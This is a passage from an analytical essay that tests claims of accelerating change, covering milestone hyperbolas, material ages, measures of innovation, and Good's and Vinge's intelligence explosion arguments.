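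The 2024 version of the list mistakenly swaps two dates from the original, putting farming at 19,200 years ago and techniques for starting fire at 11,000 years ago. The swap doesn't change the fitted curve, because the calculation uses only the dates, not which event each one belongs to.

### A hyperbola that ends in 2029

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, worked out which curve the milestones follow. Andrey Korotayev, a Russian historian and social scientist, turned each wait upside down, so that a wait of 50 years became a rate of one fiftieth of a milestone per year. He then looked for the best formula and end date together:

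$$y = \frac{2.054}{2029 - t}$$

Here $y$ is the number of milestones per year and $t$ is the year. The formula gives about one milestone per thousand years around AD 1, one per century in the 1820s, and one every year and a half in 2026. Its $R^2$ is 0.999, so it accounts for 99.9 percent of the variation. An exponential curve fits far worse. Kurzweil had printed a hyperbola a few pages after his countdown chart to explain the mathematical meaning of a singularity, but he did not notice that his own milestones followed the same kind of curve.

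Korotayev then did the same for a list by Alexander Panov, a Russian physicist, and got $1.886/(2027 - t)$. Panov and Modis had worked without knowing of each other and had no sources in common. Panov's list has 20 entries, ending with the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. Modis's list includes the first orangutan, which Panov's omits, and only the origin of life has roughly the same name and date in both. Korotayev had serious doubts about how both men chose and dated their milestones, but the agreement between the formulas persuaded him that evolution on Earth had followed a simple law for four billion years.

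Korotayev takes 2029 as a sign that the pace of change will level off and then fall, not explode, and he thinks the slowdown has already begun. His reason is that world population followed von Foerster's hyperbola, which had almost the same end date, but left that curve decades early. This is a reasonable way to treat a curve that runs to infinity, but the argument depends on the comparison with population, because neither list has an entry after 1995 and so neither can show a slowdown.

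Modis also expects a decline, partly based on an argument from physics. When someone pours cream on coffee, the cup is simple at first, complicated while the two swirl together, and simple again once they have mixed. He thinks the complexity of the universe rises and falls in the same way, and we are near the peak. But the coffee cup is a closed system, while the Earth receives energy from the Sun, and Modis himself describes the world of his milestones as an open system. The comparison also gives no date for the peak, which he gets by fitting a logistic curve to the same 28 milestones. An exponential fits them about equally well except at the last point, so his case for a peak around 2000 depends heavily on one gap between two clusters, from 1950 to 1995, which was longer than the exponential predicts.

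### Where the curve comes from

The hyperbola may say more about how people make lists than about evolution. Suppose that each milestone is $1/r$ as old as the one before, with ages measured back from the end date. If a milestone has age $a$, the next has age $a/r$, and the wait between them is

$$a - \frac{a}{r} = \frac{a(r-1)}{r}$$

The rate is one divided by the wait:

$$y = \frac{r}{r-1}\cdot\frac{1}{a}$$

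Since $a$ is the time left until the end date, this is Korotayev's formula, with $r/(r-1)$ in place of 2.054. Setting the two equal gives an $r$ of about 1.95, so the constant means only that each milestone is roughly half as old as the one before it. For Panov's list, $r$ is about 2.13.

Any list of events that thins out with age in this way produces the same curve. A forty-year-old might list being born 40 years ago, starting college 20 years ago, getting married 10 years ago and starting a new job 5 years ago. These events follow a hyperbola with a constant of 2 that reaches infinity today.

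A list of world history would likely thin out like this even if the pace of change had been constant, because older events leave fewer traces and people know more distinctions within periods close to their own. Modis put the first vertebrates, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles in one cluster, but gave the Renaissance and the Industrial Revolution a cluster each. If he had divided the history of animals as finely, his rate for that period would have been several times higher.

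The constant also depends on how many milestones are listed. Adding one between each existing pair would lower $r$ from 1.95 to 1.40 and raise the constant from about 2.1 to 3.5, though the history would be the same. Korotayev plots each rate at the start of the wait, and plotting it at the end instead would lower the constant by exactly 1.

An $R^2$ of 0.999 sounds like strong evidence against all this, but it is easy to get. If the formula were exact, the time left until 2029 divided by the wait would be 2.054 for every milestone. On the dates that Korotayev used, it varies considerably:

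| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Wait for the next | Time left ÷ wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion | 2 billion | 2.0 |
| First mammals | 210 million | 71 million | 3.0 |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 1.3 |
| Farming | 11,000 | 6,093 | 1.8 |
| Steam engine | 225 | 125 | 2.0 |
| Modern physics, cars | 100 | 50 | 2.6 |
| DNA, transistor | 50 | 45 | 1.8 |

The highest value is more than twice the lowest. But a factor of two is too small to see on a chart of these milestones, because the oldest is about 300 million times as far from 2029 as the youngest.

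The independence of Panov's and Modis's lists doesn't remove the problem either. They used different sources, but both looked back from about 2000 and chose a few dozen events to represent billions of years. Their curves are similar because they left out past events at a similar rate. They agreed on so few of the events that it is harder to believe the events produced the curve.

The end date is less secure than the fit suggests. Only the latest waits can locate it, since an error of a few decades is invisible at the scale of the dinosaurs. With a constant of 2.054, the wait after the steam engine gives an end in 2032, the wait after modern physics gives 2003, and the wait after DNA gives 2042. Different methods also give different dates for the same list:

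| List | Fitted by | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Panov | Panov | 2004 |
| Panov | Bellina and colleagues | 2016 |
| Panov | Korotayev | 2027 |
| Modis | Modis, exponential fit | about 2021 |
| Modis | Korotayev | 2029 |
| Modis | Bellina and colleagues | 2038 |

Modis's fit is exponential in the number of the milestone. Each wait between milestones is about 47 percent as long as the one before, so the waits add up to a finite time, and the fit is a hyperbola in calendar years. Bellina and colleagues used Modis's list to date the singularity to 2058, with a margin of 18 years. But they counted his ages back from 2020, which would put the Internet in 2015. Modis had counted back from 2000, so all their dates for this list should be 20 years earlier.

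None of this shows that the pace of change was constant. Stone tools did change very slowly for most of their history. But a list can have fewer entries for some periods because less happened or because its author recorded less of it, and the chart looks the same in both cases.

### Schmidhuber's halving lifetimes

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* makes the pattern even simpler. It measures history in 80-year lifetimes before 2040 and halves the number at each step. Modern humans began to spread from Africa 512 lifetimes before 2040, the bow and arrow came at 256, farming at 128, writing at 64, and the ancient Greeks at 32. The halving continues down to the World Wide Web at half a lifetime, which is the year 2000. In the terms of the previous section, $r$ is exactly 2. Schmidhuber (2007) continues the list with steps around 2020 and 2030, after which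 there would be infinitely many more before 2040.

He allows each date an error of about 10 percent, which is about 4,000 years for a date 512 lifetimes ago. An event placed at random on a logarithmic timeline would fall within one of the permitted ranges almost 30 percent of the time. Several steps also group multiple events. The step at eight lifetimes ago, around 1400, includes the height of the Mongol Empire, a century earlier, and the beginning of the Scientific Revolution, more than a century later.

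Schmidhuber himself made the best criticism of his list. He was born in 1963, very much wanted to witness the end point, and did not expect to live long past 2040, so he suspected that he was noticing the patterns he wanted to find. He also suggested a more general explanation, that people may give equal amounts of memory to periods that double in length as they go back. The period between two and four lifetimes ago would then get as much attention as the one between four and eight, and history books would have the same bias. Important events would always seem to be speeding up towards the reader's own time, and there would always be people predicting that an end point was near.

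He illustrated this with an imaginary historian in 1525. Printing with movable type had reached Europe around 1444, Columbus crossed the Atlantic 48 years later, and the Reformation began about 24 years after that. If the intervals kept halving, the next ones would last 12 years, 6 years, 3 years and so on, and history would end in 1540. All three events were important, and the halving is nearly exact, but the calculation fails for the same reason as the forty-year-old's list. It treats the gaps between a few memorable events from the recent past as a law. Henry Adams made a real forecast of this kind, that thought would reach its limit in 1921.

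Schmidhuber's explanation would be stronger with evidence from old histories. If the bias is real, chronicles from 1525 should list many events from the preceding decades that modern books leave out, and the apparent acceleration should come later in books written later. His argument makes this likely, but he gives no counts of such entries.

### Can recombination explain the hyperbola?

The recombination model that Bellina and colleagues propose would produce the curve without any bias. If there are $M_t$ elements at step $t$, then

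$$M_{t+1} = M_t + \nu\sum_{i=1}^{M_t} \alpha^i \binom{M_t}{i}$$

The term in brackets is the number of ways to choose $i$ elements from $M_t$. The factor $\alpha$ is below 1, so larger combinations succeed less often, and $\nu$ sets the time scale. By the binomial theorem the sum equals $(1+\alpha)^{M_t} - 1$, so each additional element multiplies the supply of new ones by roughly $1+\alpha$.

If time runs continuously, the rate $y$ at which elements appear obeys

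$$\frac{dy}{dt} = \beta y^2, \qquad y = \frac{1}{\beta(t_s - t)}, \qquad \beta = \ln(1+\alpha)$$

This is Korotayev's hyperbola again, with $1/\beta$ as the constant.

The version with steps never reaches infinity, because each step adds up a finite number of finite terms. For example, suppose there are five elements at the start and one in a hundred combinations succeeds at each step, whatever their size. In continuous time, the number of elements becomes infinite after about 4.6 steps, because each new element can be used in further combinations immediately instead of at the next step. In the step version, there are about 8 elements after five steps, about 31 after seven, and about 20 million after eight. After nine steps, the number of elements has more than six million digits.

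Bellina and colleagues use this difference to forecast milestones beyond the supposed singularity. With the 20-year correction, their next two milestones are due in 2025 and 2045, after waits of 30 and 20 years. But this calculation still leads to a singularity, because it moves forward one milestone at a time and each wait is about two thirds of the one before. The waits add up to a finite total, with infinitely many milestones before about 2083. An equation with steps avoids an end date only if the steps don't keep shrinking in this way.

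The fit to the milestones also can't confirm the mechanism. Bellina and colleagues estimate $\alpha$ at 0.67 for Modis's list and 0.84 for Panov's, and interpret it as the share of combinations that succeed. But $\beta$ depends only on the spacing of the list, since $1/\beta$ plays the same role as $r/(r-1)$. If Modis had added a milestone between each pair, the apparent success rate would have fallen by about half. It is also hard to see how the elements would combine, since they include the formation of the Milky Way, an asteroid collision and the fall of Rome.

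Patents are a better case for recombination, because inventors do combine technologies. The US patent office labels every patent with codes for the technologies it uses. Bellina and colleagues counted patents from 1800 to 2020 and found that the number grew rapidly until about 1860 and exponentially after that. The number of distinct codes rose in roughly a straight line until 1980 and had reached 160,586 by 2020. In their fit, the number of patents doubles with about every 16,600 new codes, and by 2020 there were about 820 new patents for each new code.

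The patent model uses the same sum over combinations but doesn't predict a singularity. Every new milestone becomes an element for further combinations, whereas patents combine codes but don't become codes, so the number of patents can become infinite by a fixed date only if the number of codes does. Patent counts are also imperfect, since laws change and most patents matter little. But nobody chose these patents individually for their historical importance, and their number grows exponentially, while the milestone lists show hyperbolic growth.

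### Who decides whether AI counts?

The milestone formulas do make forecasts that people can check. This table gives the next two milestones after 1995, with the dates for Korotayev's formula calculated one wait at a time:

| Forecast | Next milestone | The one after |
|---|---|---|
| Modis, exponential fit | 2009 | 2015 |
| Korotayev | 2012 | 2020 |
| Bellina and colleagues, corrected | 2025 | 2045 |
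| Modis, logistic fit | 2033 | 2078 |

Modis's exponential fit predicted three more milestones in 2018, 2020 and 2021. He reports that none of the five appeared. He writes that there had been many smaller advances but nothing like the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy, and he takes this as support for his logistic fit.

The exponential fit has probably failed, since even an enthusiast would struggle to name five events of that size between 2009 and 2021. But Modis was judging between two of his own curves, by a standard he had not set in advance. Around 2000 he was willing to count the Internet and the genome as a milestone only five years old, and an equally generous judge in 2024 might have counted AI. Modis allows that a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and other fields could qualify as the milestone of 2033. He also mentions that Boyer suggested, for that milestone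 and the next, that humans would devastate the environment and then disappear. The forecast gives very little indication of what will happen, since such different outcomes could fulfil it.

How accurate Kurzweil's predictions seem can depend heavily on who judges them. In 2010 he judged 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 to be entirely or essentially correct. John Rennie examined some of them in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* and was much less impressed. For example, Kurzweil had predicted that displays in eyeglasses would project images into people's eyes. He counted this as correct because some such devices existed and he hadn't said they would be common.

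The result depends on whether AI counts as a milestone and, if so, on its date. In June 2024 Kurzweil said that the AI revolution had started two years earlier. If it counts as a milestone of 2022, it came 27 years after the 1995 milestone, well below the previous interval of 45 years. The milestones would then be speeding up again, and Modis's peak would look premature. Korotayev's formula would also be wrong, because it predicted an interval of only 17 years. If AI doesn't count, or if its milestone belongs to some later date, the logistic fit remains viable until 2033. A fair test would need a rule, set beforehand, for what counts as a milestone and who decides.

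Even with an agreed date, AI would be only one more point on the chart, with the same weight as the first orangutan. Kurzweil expects much more from it. In 2001 he imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster, for whom a year would be like a millennium. Yet he treated their arrival as the next step on a curve that human inventors had produced. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to this extrapolation.

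## Old materials in use, and the measured pace of invention

A milestone chart marks the steam engine with a single point at the date it first appeared, without showing how many people used it or for how long. In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), the British historian David Edgerton argued that this focus on first appearances distorts the history of technology, because most of what people use at any time is old. He wanted historians to study technologies while they were in use, as well as when they were invented. Records of use can show whether one material really gives way to the next, as the names of the ages suggest. Other researchers have tried to measure directly how fast people invent, which records of use can't show.

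### The age of the horse

Edgerton's *Creole technologies and global histories* dates the age of horsepower by maximum use, which in Britain puts it in the early twentieth century. Most timelines would put it well before the railways. Railways increased the need for horses, because the goods they carried over long distances had to be taken the last few miles by cart. In 1924 the London, Midland and Scottish Railway owned about 10,000 horses, as many as it had locomotives, and just over 1,000 motor vehicles. American farms had 11 million horses in 1880 and more than 21 million in 1915. At the beginning of 1945 the German army, famous for its tanks, had 1.2 million horses.

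The growth of industry and cities created new work for these horses, so Edgerton doesn't think they were left over from an earlier era. An old technology can also return after a newer one has replaced it. Cuba had 500,000 oxen in 1960 and only 163,000 in 1990, after decades of Soviet farm machinery. When the Soviet bloc collapsed and the supplies stopped, the government bred and trained oxen again. By the late 1990s there were 380,000, and they had taken over the work of 40,000 tractors.

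Dating technologies by their use also brings in places that invented little. Oxford University Press's summary of *The Shock of the Old* gives the example of corrugated iron, a cheap, light and durable material that became far more common in poor countries than it ever was in rich ones. A list of inventions would mention it once, in Britain in the 1820s. In *How uses, not innovations, drive human technology*, a review of the book, Shapin concludes from such cases that the newest technologies are rarely the most significant. *American Scientist*'s review was more cautious and asked how far historians should take this approach, since a history of every technology in use would have no obvious limits.

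Dating a technology by its year of maximum use works well for the horse, because the number of horses later fell. It works less well for anything still growing, since the peak is always the most recent year.

### Coal mines that ran on wood

Energy has its own version of the material ages. In the 1970s the Italian physicist Cesare Marchetti drew a graph in which wood gave way to coal, coal to oil, and oil to natural gas, with nuclear and solar power to follow. Gross and Needham (2026) count it among the most iconic pictures in the history of energy. The changes looked so regular to Marchetti that he wrote of the energy system as if it had "a schedule, a will, and a clock".

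Jean-Baptiste Fressoz, a French historian who credits Edgerton as an inspiration, argues in *More and More and More* that such histories mislead because they show shares instead of amounts. Suppose a country gets 10 units of energy from wood and nothing from coal, and a century later gets 10 from wood and 90 from coal. Wood's share has fallen from 100 percent to 10, though people burn as much wood as before. Fressoz finds that the world now burns about 2 billion cubic metres of wood a year, three times as much as a century ago. People mined 95 percent of all coal after 1900, when the supposed age of coal was already well advanced. Even the shares didn't follow Marchetti's schedule, because coal's share rose again relative to oil's around the beginning of this century.

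Fressoz's best example is the timber that held up the roofs of coal mines. The rock bent the wooden props, so miners had to keep replacing them. In a CNRS News interview, *The myth of energy transition* (2025), he says that British mines in the early twentieth century used between 3 and 4.5 million cubic metres of timber a year. A century or more earlier, Britain had burned 3.6 million cubic metres of firewood a year. The older figure falls within the newer range, so the amounts were similar, though the mines did not necessarily use more.

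Props also need larger trees than firewood does, and Fressoz estimates that they take four times as much land. On these figures, the mines needed 3.3 to 5 times as much forest as the earlier fireplaces. Fressoz puts the increase in forest land at six to seven times, so he must have included other wood or assumed a higher total. Either way, switching to coal could not have ended Britain's dependence on forests, although many of the forests were now abroad.

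The example is weaker as evidence that coal didn't replace wood as a fuel. British mines produced about 225 million tonnes of coal in 1900. Getting the same heat from firewood would have taken roughly 700 million cubic metres a year, nearly two hundred times what the country had burned before. A graph of shares correctly shows that coal had become Britain's main source of heat, but it leaves out the wood needed to mine the coal. Coal's dependence on wood also weakened in the second half of the twentieth century, as The Pensive Quill (2025) notes in a review of the book.

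Other materials depend on one another in similar ways. Making steel for cars takes coal, and the cars then burn oil. La Vie des idées notes that modern forestry depends on oil through its use of machinery, fertilizers and pesticides. Whaling peaked in 1960, a century after the first American oil boom, although whale oil is the usual example of a fuel that disappeared and petroleum is often credited with saving the whales. Diesel ships helped whalers kill about 760,000 sperm whales in the twentieth century, three times as many as in the nineteenth, and industry used whale oil in products such as margarine and lubricants.

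Fressoz accepts that one technology can replace another. Diesel engines replaced steam engines in the 1920s and 1930s, and electric light made the kerosene lamp obsolete. But he told Cambise, François-Mansuy and colleagues, in *Beyond “Transitionism”* (2026), that the history of materials is "a very boring story", because almost everything in it grows. In the 2000s, for example, car headlights alone used more oil than the whole world had used in 1900, when oil was mainly for lighting.

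The world uses less of some old materials than it once did. The use of sheep's wool has fallen by a third since the 1950s, and bans have greatly reduced the use of asbestos. But the total weight of materials that the world economy used rose about twelvefold in the twentieth century. Population rose almost fourfold, so the average person used roughly three times as much.

### Steel, cement and wood today

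In *The Modern World Can’t Exist Without These Four Ingredients*, the energy scholar Vaclav Smil names cement, steel, plastics and ammonia as the materials that modern societies can least do without. He puts ammonia first because nearly half the world's people depend on food grown with fertilizers made from it. Few historians would name an age after ammonia, perhaps because it isn't an object that museums can display.

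These are recent world totals for three of Smil's materials and for wood:

| Material | Year | Weight (million tonnes) | Volume (million cubic metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cement | 2025 | 3,800 | about 1,200 |
| Wood | 2022 | about 2,000 | about 4,000 |
| Steel | 2025 | 1,849 | about 240 |
| Plastics | about 2020 | nearly 400 | about 400 |

The steel figure comes from *World Steel in Figures 2026* (2026), the yearbook of the industry association worldsteel. The cement figure is Hatfield's estimate for the US Geological Survey, in *Cement* (2026). Down To Earth's *Global industrial wood production peaks, demand likely to rise through 2050* reports the wood total from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), and the plastics figure comes from Smil. Conversions between weight and volume use typical densities.

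Which material defines the present age depends on the unit of measurement, as the answer did with Henry Adams's square roots. Cement ranks first by weight and wood ranks first by volume. Plastics are also ahead of steel by volume.

Neither steel nor cement production is growing at the moment. The world made 189 million tonnes of steel in 1950 and a record 1,963 million in 2021, but output in 2025 was about 6 percent below that record. Cement production fell from 3.9 billion tonnes in 2024 to 3.8 billion in 2025. Fressoz's rule that the use of materials just grows is therefore too simple, but no new material has displaced either one. Chinese steel output fell by 44 million tonnes in 2025 while the world total fell by only 38 million, so the rest of the world made slightly more. China also accounts for the fall in cement.

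Growth in steel output has stalled before. Output grew by about 5 percent a year from 1950 to 1975 and by less than 1 percent a year over the next two decades. That slowdown did not end the age of steel, because production more than doubled between 1995 and 2015.

Wood harvests also grew unevenly, staying near 3.5 billion cubic metres a year for two decades after 1990, then rising to a record of about 4 billion in 2022. The harvest of wood for industry rather than fuel grew by 2 percent in 2024, to about 1.96 billion cubic metres, according to FAO's *Global forest products trade and production show signs of recovery in 2024*. FAO's *Forest product data* lists India as the largest consumer of wood fuel, with 15 percent of the world total, and the United States as the largest consumer of industrial wood, with 16 percent.

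Wood use per person has fallen, though, from about 0.66 cubic metres in 1990 to about 0.5 in 2022. Total use matters more for forests and the climate, which are Fressoz's main concern, but use per person may better show how much ordinary life depends on wood.

### What could "Silicon Age" mean?

If an age takes its name from the material people use most, there has never been a Silicon Age. Chipmakers bought about 12 billion square inches of silicon wafers in 2024. At the usual thickness, these weigh about 14,000 tonnes, and the world's steelworks produce that much steel in four minutes. A Plastic Age is more plausible, at least by volume, but some early plastics were made from older materials. In the 1950s, American factories made 200,000 tonnes of cellophane a year from wood.

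Silicon is also less essential than some older materials. Smil points out that rich countries had plenty of food, good schools and good health care before the 1970s without any microchips, but they could not have managed without steel or ammonia.

A defender of material ages can reply that a new era begins when a material makes something new possible, regardless of how many tons of it people use or whether they depend on it. Bronze made long, slim swords possible, and silicon made cheap computers possible. Thomsen named his ages after the material of cutting tools, and people in Bronze Age Denmark surely used far more wood, clay and stone than bronze. They could have survived without bronze, as their ancestors had.

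This is the most sensible meaning of "Silicon Age", and it answers much of Edgerton's and Fressoz's criticism of such labels. But under this meaning, an age no longer ends when the next begins. People can still do everything that steel made possible in the nineteenth century, and they do more of it than ever. The length of an era is then the time until the next important possibility, and somebody has to decide which possibilities are important, so the material eras become another list of milestones.

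Henry Bessemer patented a cheap way to make steel in 1856, Leo Baekeland invented Bakelite, the first fully synthetic plastic, in 1907, and engineers made the first silicon transistors in 1954. The gaps are 51 and 47 years. By 2026 another 72 years had passed without an agreed successor to silicon, so on this list the eras have stopped getting shorter. If the age of plastics begins instead with celluloid, which went on sale around 1870, the first two gaps are 14 and 84 years. Dating the eras by wide use would change the gaps again, because few people owned anything with a silicon chip in it until the 1970s.

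The label also leaves out most of what happened within the era. A chip from 2026 uses much the same silicon as one from 1971, but it can do far more because engineers have learned to fit more transistors on it. A measure of that progress has to count inventions or improvements, because the material can stay the same throughout.

### Innovations per head

In 2005 Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre in California, argued that innovation had been slowing down for more than a century. In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation*, he took about 7,200 events from a reference book on the history of science and technology and divided the number in each decade by the world's population. The rate peaked in 1873. By 2005 it had fallen to about seven innovations a year per billion people, the same as in 1600, and he expected it to reach the level of the Dark Ages by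 2024. US patents per head of the American population peaked in 1915.

Kurzweil objected that the list was arbitrary and therefore didn't measure innovation. The criticism is fair, but it applies at least as well to the milestone lists behind his own charts, which have a few dozen entries instead of thousands. The futurist John Smart argued that much innovation now happens inside machines and complex products, where compilers of reference books don't notice it. A modern car, for example, contains thousands of improvements that no general history will list.

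Huebner's result also depends heavily on dividing by population. Seven innovations per billion people per year come to about 45 a year in 2005 but only about 4 in 1600, so on the same data the world was producing more than ten times as many important innovations a year in 2005. Much of the population growth since 1873 took place in countries where few people had a chance to do research, so the fall per head doesn't show that inventors had become less productive. It does count against Kremer's simple model, in which everyone has the same chance of inventing something. Testing the forecast for 2024 would require a new list compiled by the same standard, and the length of a reference book limits how many innovations it can include.

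### Are papers and patents less disruptive?

Using citations avoids relying on one editor's choice of events. In *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents to see whether each one had changed the direction of its field or mainly added to earlier work. If later scientists cite a paper but no longer cite the papers it was built on, it has presumably made the older ones less necessary. If they keep citing both, it has strengthened the existing line of work.

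The measure, called the CD index, looks at works from the following five years:

$$CD = \frac{n_F - n_B}{n_F + n_B + n_R}$$

Here $n_F$ is the number of later works that cite only the paper being scored, $n_B$ is the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and $n_R$ is the number that cite only its references. The index runs from 1, for a paper that completely displaces its predecessors, to −1. Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham, which made quantum calculations much easier but built closely on earlier theory, scores −0.22.

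Between 1945 and 2010, the average disruptiveness of papers fell by 92 percent in the social sciences and by almost 100 percent in the physical sciences. For patents, it fell by 79 to 92 percent from 1980 to 2010, depending on the field. The number of highly disruptive papers and patents each year stayed about the same, but the amount of less disruptive work grew, which lowered the average.

A group led by Vincent Holst argued in 2024 that missing data had produced most of this decline. If a database lists no references for a paper, it can't record later papers as citing those references, so $n_B$ and $n_R$ are both zero and the paper scores the maximum of 1. Old records lack references much more often than new ones. Suppose papers with complete records average 0.02 in both periods, but 20 percent of early records and 1 percent of later ones have no references. The overall average then falls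 from about 0.22 to 0.03, a decline of 86 percent, though science hasn't changed. When Holst's group removed the papers with no listed references, the decline nearly disappeared.

Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that the critics had used a database with nearly three times as many such papers as their own. Even with the critics' data and exclusions, they found a decline that was statistically significant and, they argued, large enough to matter. With millions of papers, even a tiny change will be statistically significant, so the size of the decline matters more. The original figures of 92 to 100 percent now look much too high to rely on.

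Longer reference lists in later papers can also lower a paper's score. A paper with $n_F = 6$, $n_B = 2$ and $n_R = 2$ scores 0.4. If later authors cite more old papers, so that $n_R$ rises to 12, the same paper scores 0.2. The patent data began in 1976 and lacked references to older patents, so early patents seemed to have few predecessors. When Jeffrey Macher and colleagues restored those references in 2024, the decline became much smaller.

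The number of highly disruptive works stayed stable over those decades, even as the number of papers grew enormously. This may be the most useful result for the question of acceleration, though it comes from the same disputed index. It gives no sign that breakthroughs are dying out, but if their pace had quickened, the yearly number should have risen.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared progress with the effort that went into it. Their paper, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), starts from a simple equation:

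$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \alpha S$$

Here $A$ is a measure of technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, $S$ is the number of researchers, and $\alpha$ is research productivity, the percentage improvement per researcher. Research budgets are easier to find than head counts, so Bloom and his co-authors estimated $S$ by dividing spending by the wages of highly skilled workers.

Their most famous example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This growth rate, about 35 percent a year, stayed roughly constant from 1971 to 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold. Research productivity, measured as the percentage improvement per researcher, therefore fell to one eighteenth of its 1971 level, a decline of almost 7 percent a year.

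A technology can improve exponentially while research on it becomes less productive, provided the number of researchers grows fast enough. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, and each doubling took on average about 14 percent more researchers than the one before. The industry kept to its two-year schedule by hiring them. If the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level and the difficulty had risen in the same way with each doubling, the first doubling would still have taken about two years, but one as difficult as those in 2014 would have taken 36. There would have been about ten doublings over the whole period, and the number of transistors would have increased about a thousandfold instead of about three-millionfold.

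The result depends on measuring progress in percentages. Doubling the transistor count of Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, meant adding 2,300 transistors, while a doubling in 2014 meant adding billions. Measured by transistors added, researchers had become far more productive. Percentages are the right way to test the theory that a constant number of researchers produces constant exponential growth, and the theory fails in this case, but they may not be the right way to measure what a better chip is worth to its users.

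Bloom and his co-authors found a similar pattern in crop yields and new drugs. For the US economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41, so growth was only a little more than half as fast as in the 1930s. In Kremer's model, 23 times as many inventors should have made technology improve 23 times as fast, because research productivity is essentially his constant $g$, the inventiveness of the average person.

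The figures for the whole economy are less secure than those for chips because they rely on productivity growth, which also depends on things like competition and how well firms are run. In *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), Teresa Fort and colleagues followed the patents of US firms over 46 years and found that patents per researcher had risen. They found little sign of a general decline in high-quality patents, and the link between patents and firms' growth was fairly stable. Growth unrelated to patents had weakened. If they are right, Bloom's estimate attributes to research a slowdown that largely had other causes. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since firms also file them to keep competitors out. Fort's findings don't affect the Moore's law result, which is based on transistor counts rather than economic growth.

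Bloom and his co-authors calculate that, across the whole economy, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth per person constant. It can do so for a while by training more scientists and recruiting from abroad, but, as Price saw, the number of scientists can't grow faster than the population forever. After that, steady growth would require researchers to become more productive, or something other than people to do part of the research.

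## The argument that intelligence is not one more tool

People made every invention on the lists and curves so far. Since the 1960s, several writers have argued that artificial intelligence can't simply be the next age after silicon, because a machine that invents would change the process that produces the ages.

### Good and Vinge

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Since people had designed it, it could presumably design a machine better than itself. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.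 The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

This is a good argument for one improvement, but an explosion needs many, and later ones may be smaller. Suppose the machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, which designs one 5 percent better, and the gains keep halving. No later machine is ever more than about 21 percent better than the first. The philosopher David Chalmers, quoted in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013), stated the missing assumption, that an increase in a system's intelligence has to produce an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If it produces much less, Good's machine leads to a few better machines and then a plateau.

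I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but the missed date doesn't weaken his argument, which is about what such a machine would do once it existed.

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge made superhuman intelligence the defining feature of the singularity. John von Neumann had used the word in the 1950s for the point to which accelerating progress seemed to lead. But Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, took von Neumann to mean ordinary progress, which would bring only more riches than people could absorb. Vinge compared the coming change to the rise of humans. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can test possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines able to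 do this at much higher speeds would be as far beyond people as people are beyond other animals. He wrote that they would not be humankind's tools, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees".

Vinge also distinguished a faster mind from a better one. A dog's mind running at very high speed might live through a thousand years of experience without reaching a single human insight, so speed alone may be worth little if a mind lacks the right abilities. Vinge thought most speculation about superintelligence imagined only human minds running faster.

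Vinge dated the event by the steady improvement of computer hardware, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He used the trend only for the years in which people would still be designing the hardware, which is consistent with his expectation that all the old models would fail. He also said the forecast could fail if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed. The computers of 1992 might then have been ten billion times too weak to match a brain, and hardware would stop improving before it was powerful enough, because engineers couldn't automate the design of ever more complex machines.

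Part of Vinge's essay makes it harder to separate tools from intelligence. Vinge thought that better networks and interfaces might produce superhuman intelligence before AI did, and that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. On this view, a tool can become part of a mind, and every improvement in access to information raises intelligence a little. Writing also affected thinking, so AI breaks the series only if it affects thinking much more strongly or in a way that leads to further gains.

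### Three schools

In an essay for MIRI (2007), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, Yudkowsky complained that people were mashing different ideas together under the word "singularity". He separated three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim:

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up | Change follows smooth curves, which show when new technologies will arrive | Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Toffler |
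| Event horizon | Human brains produced all past progress, and technology will soon improve on them, so the future will be different in kind | Only a mind at least as intelligent could predict what comes afterwards | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds that can improve minds form a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence shoots up towards physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

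The core claims support one another. If technological advances help produce further advances, they may eventually include ways to improve minds. The improved minds could work on further improvements, leading to a world that people today would have trouble imagining. A reader can accept these claims without believing in a precise date or a runaway process.

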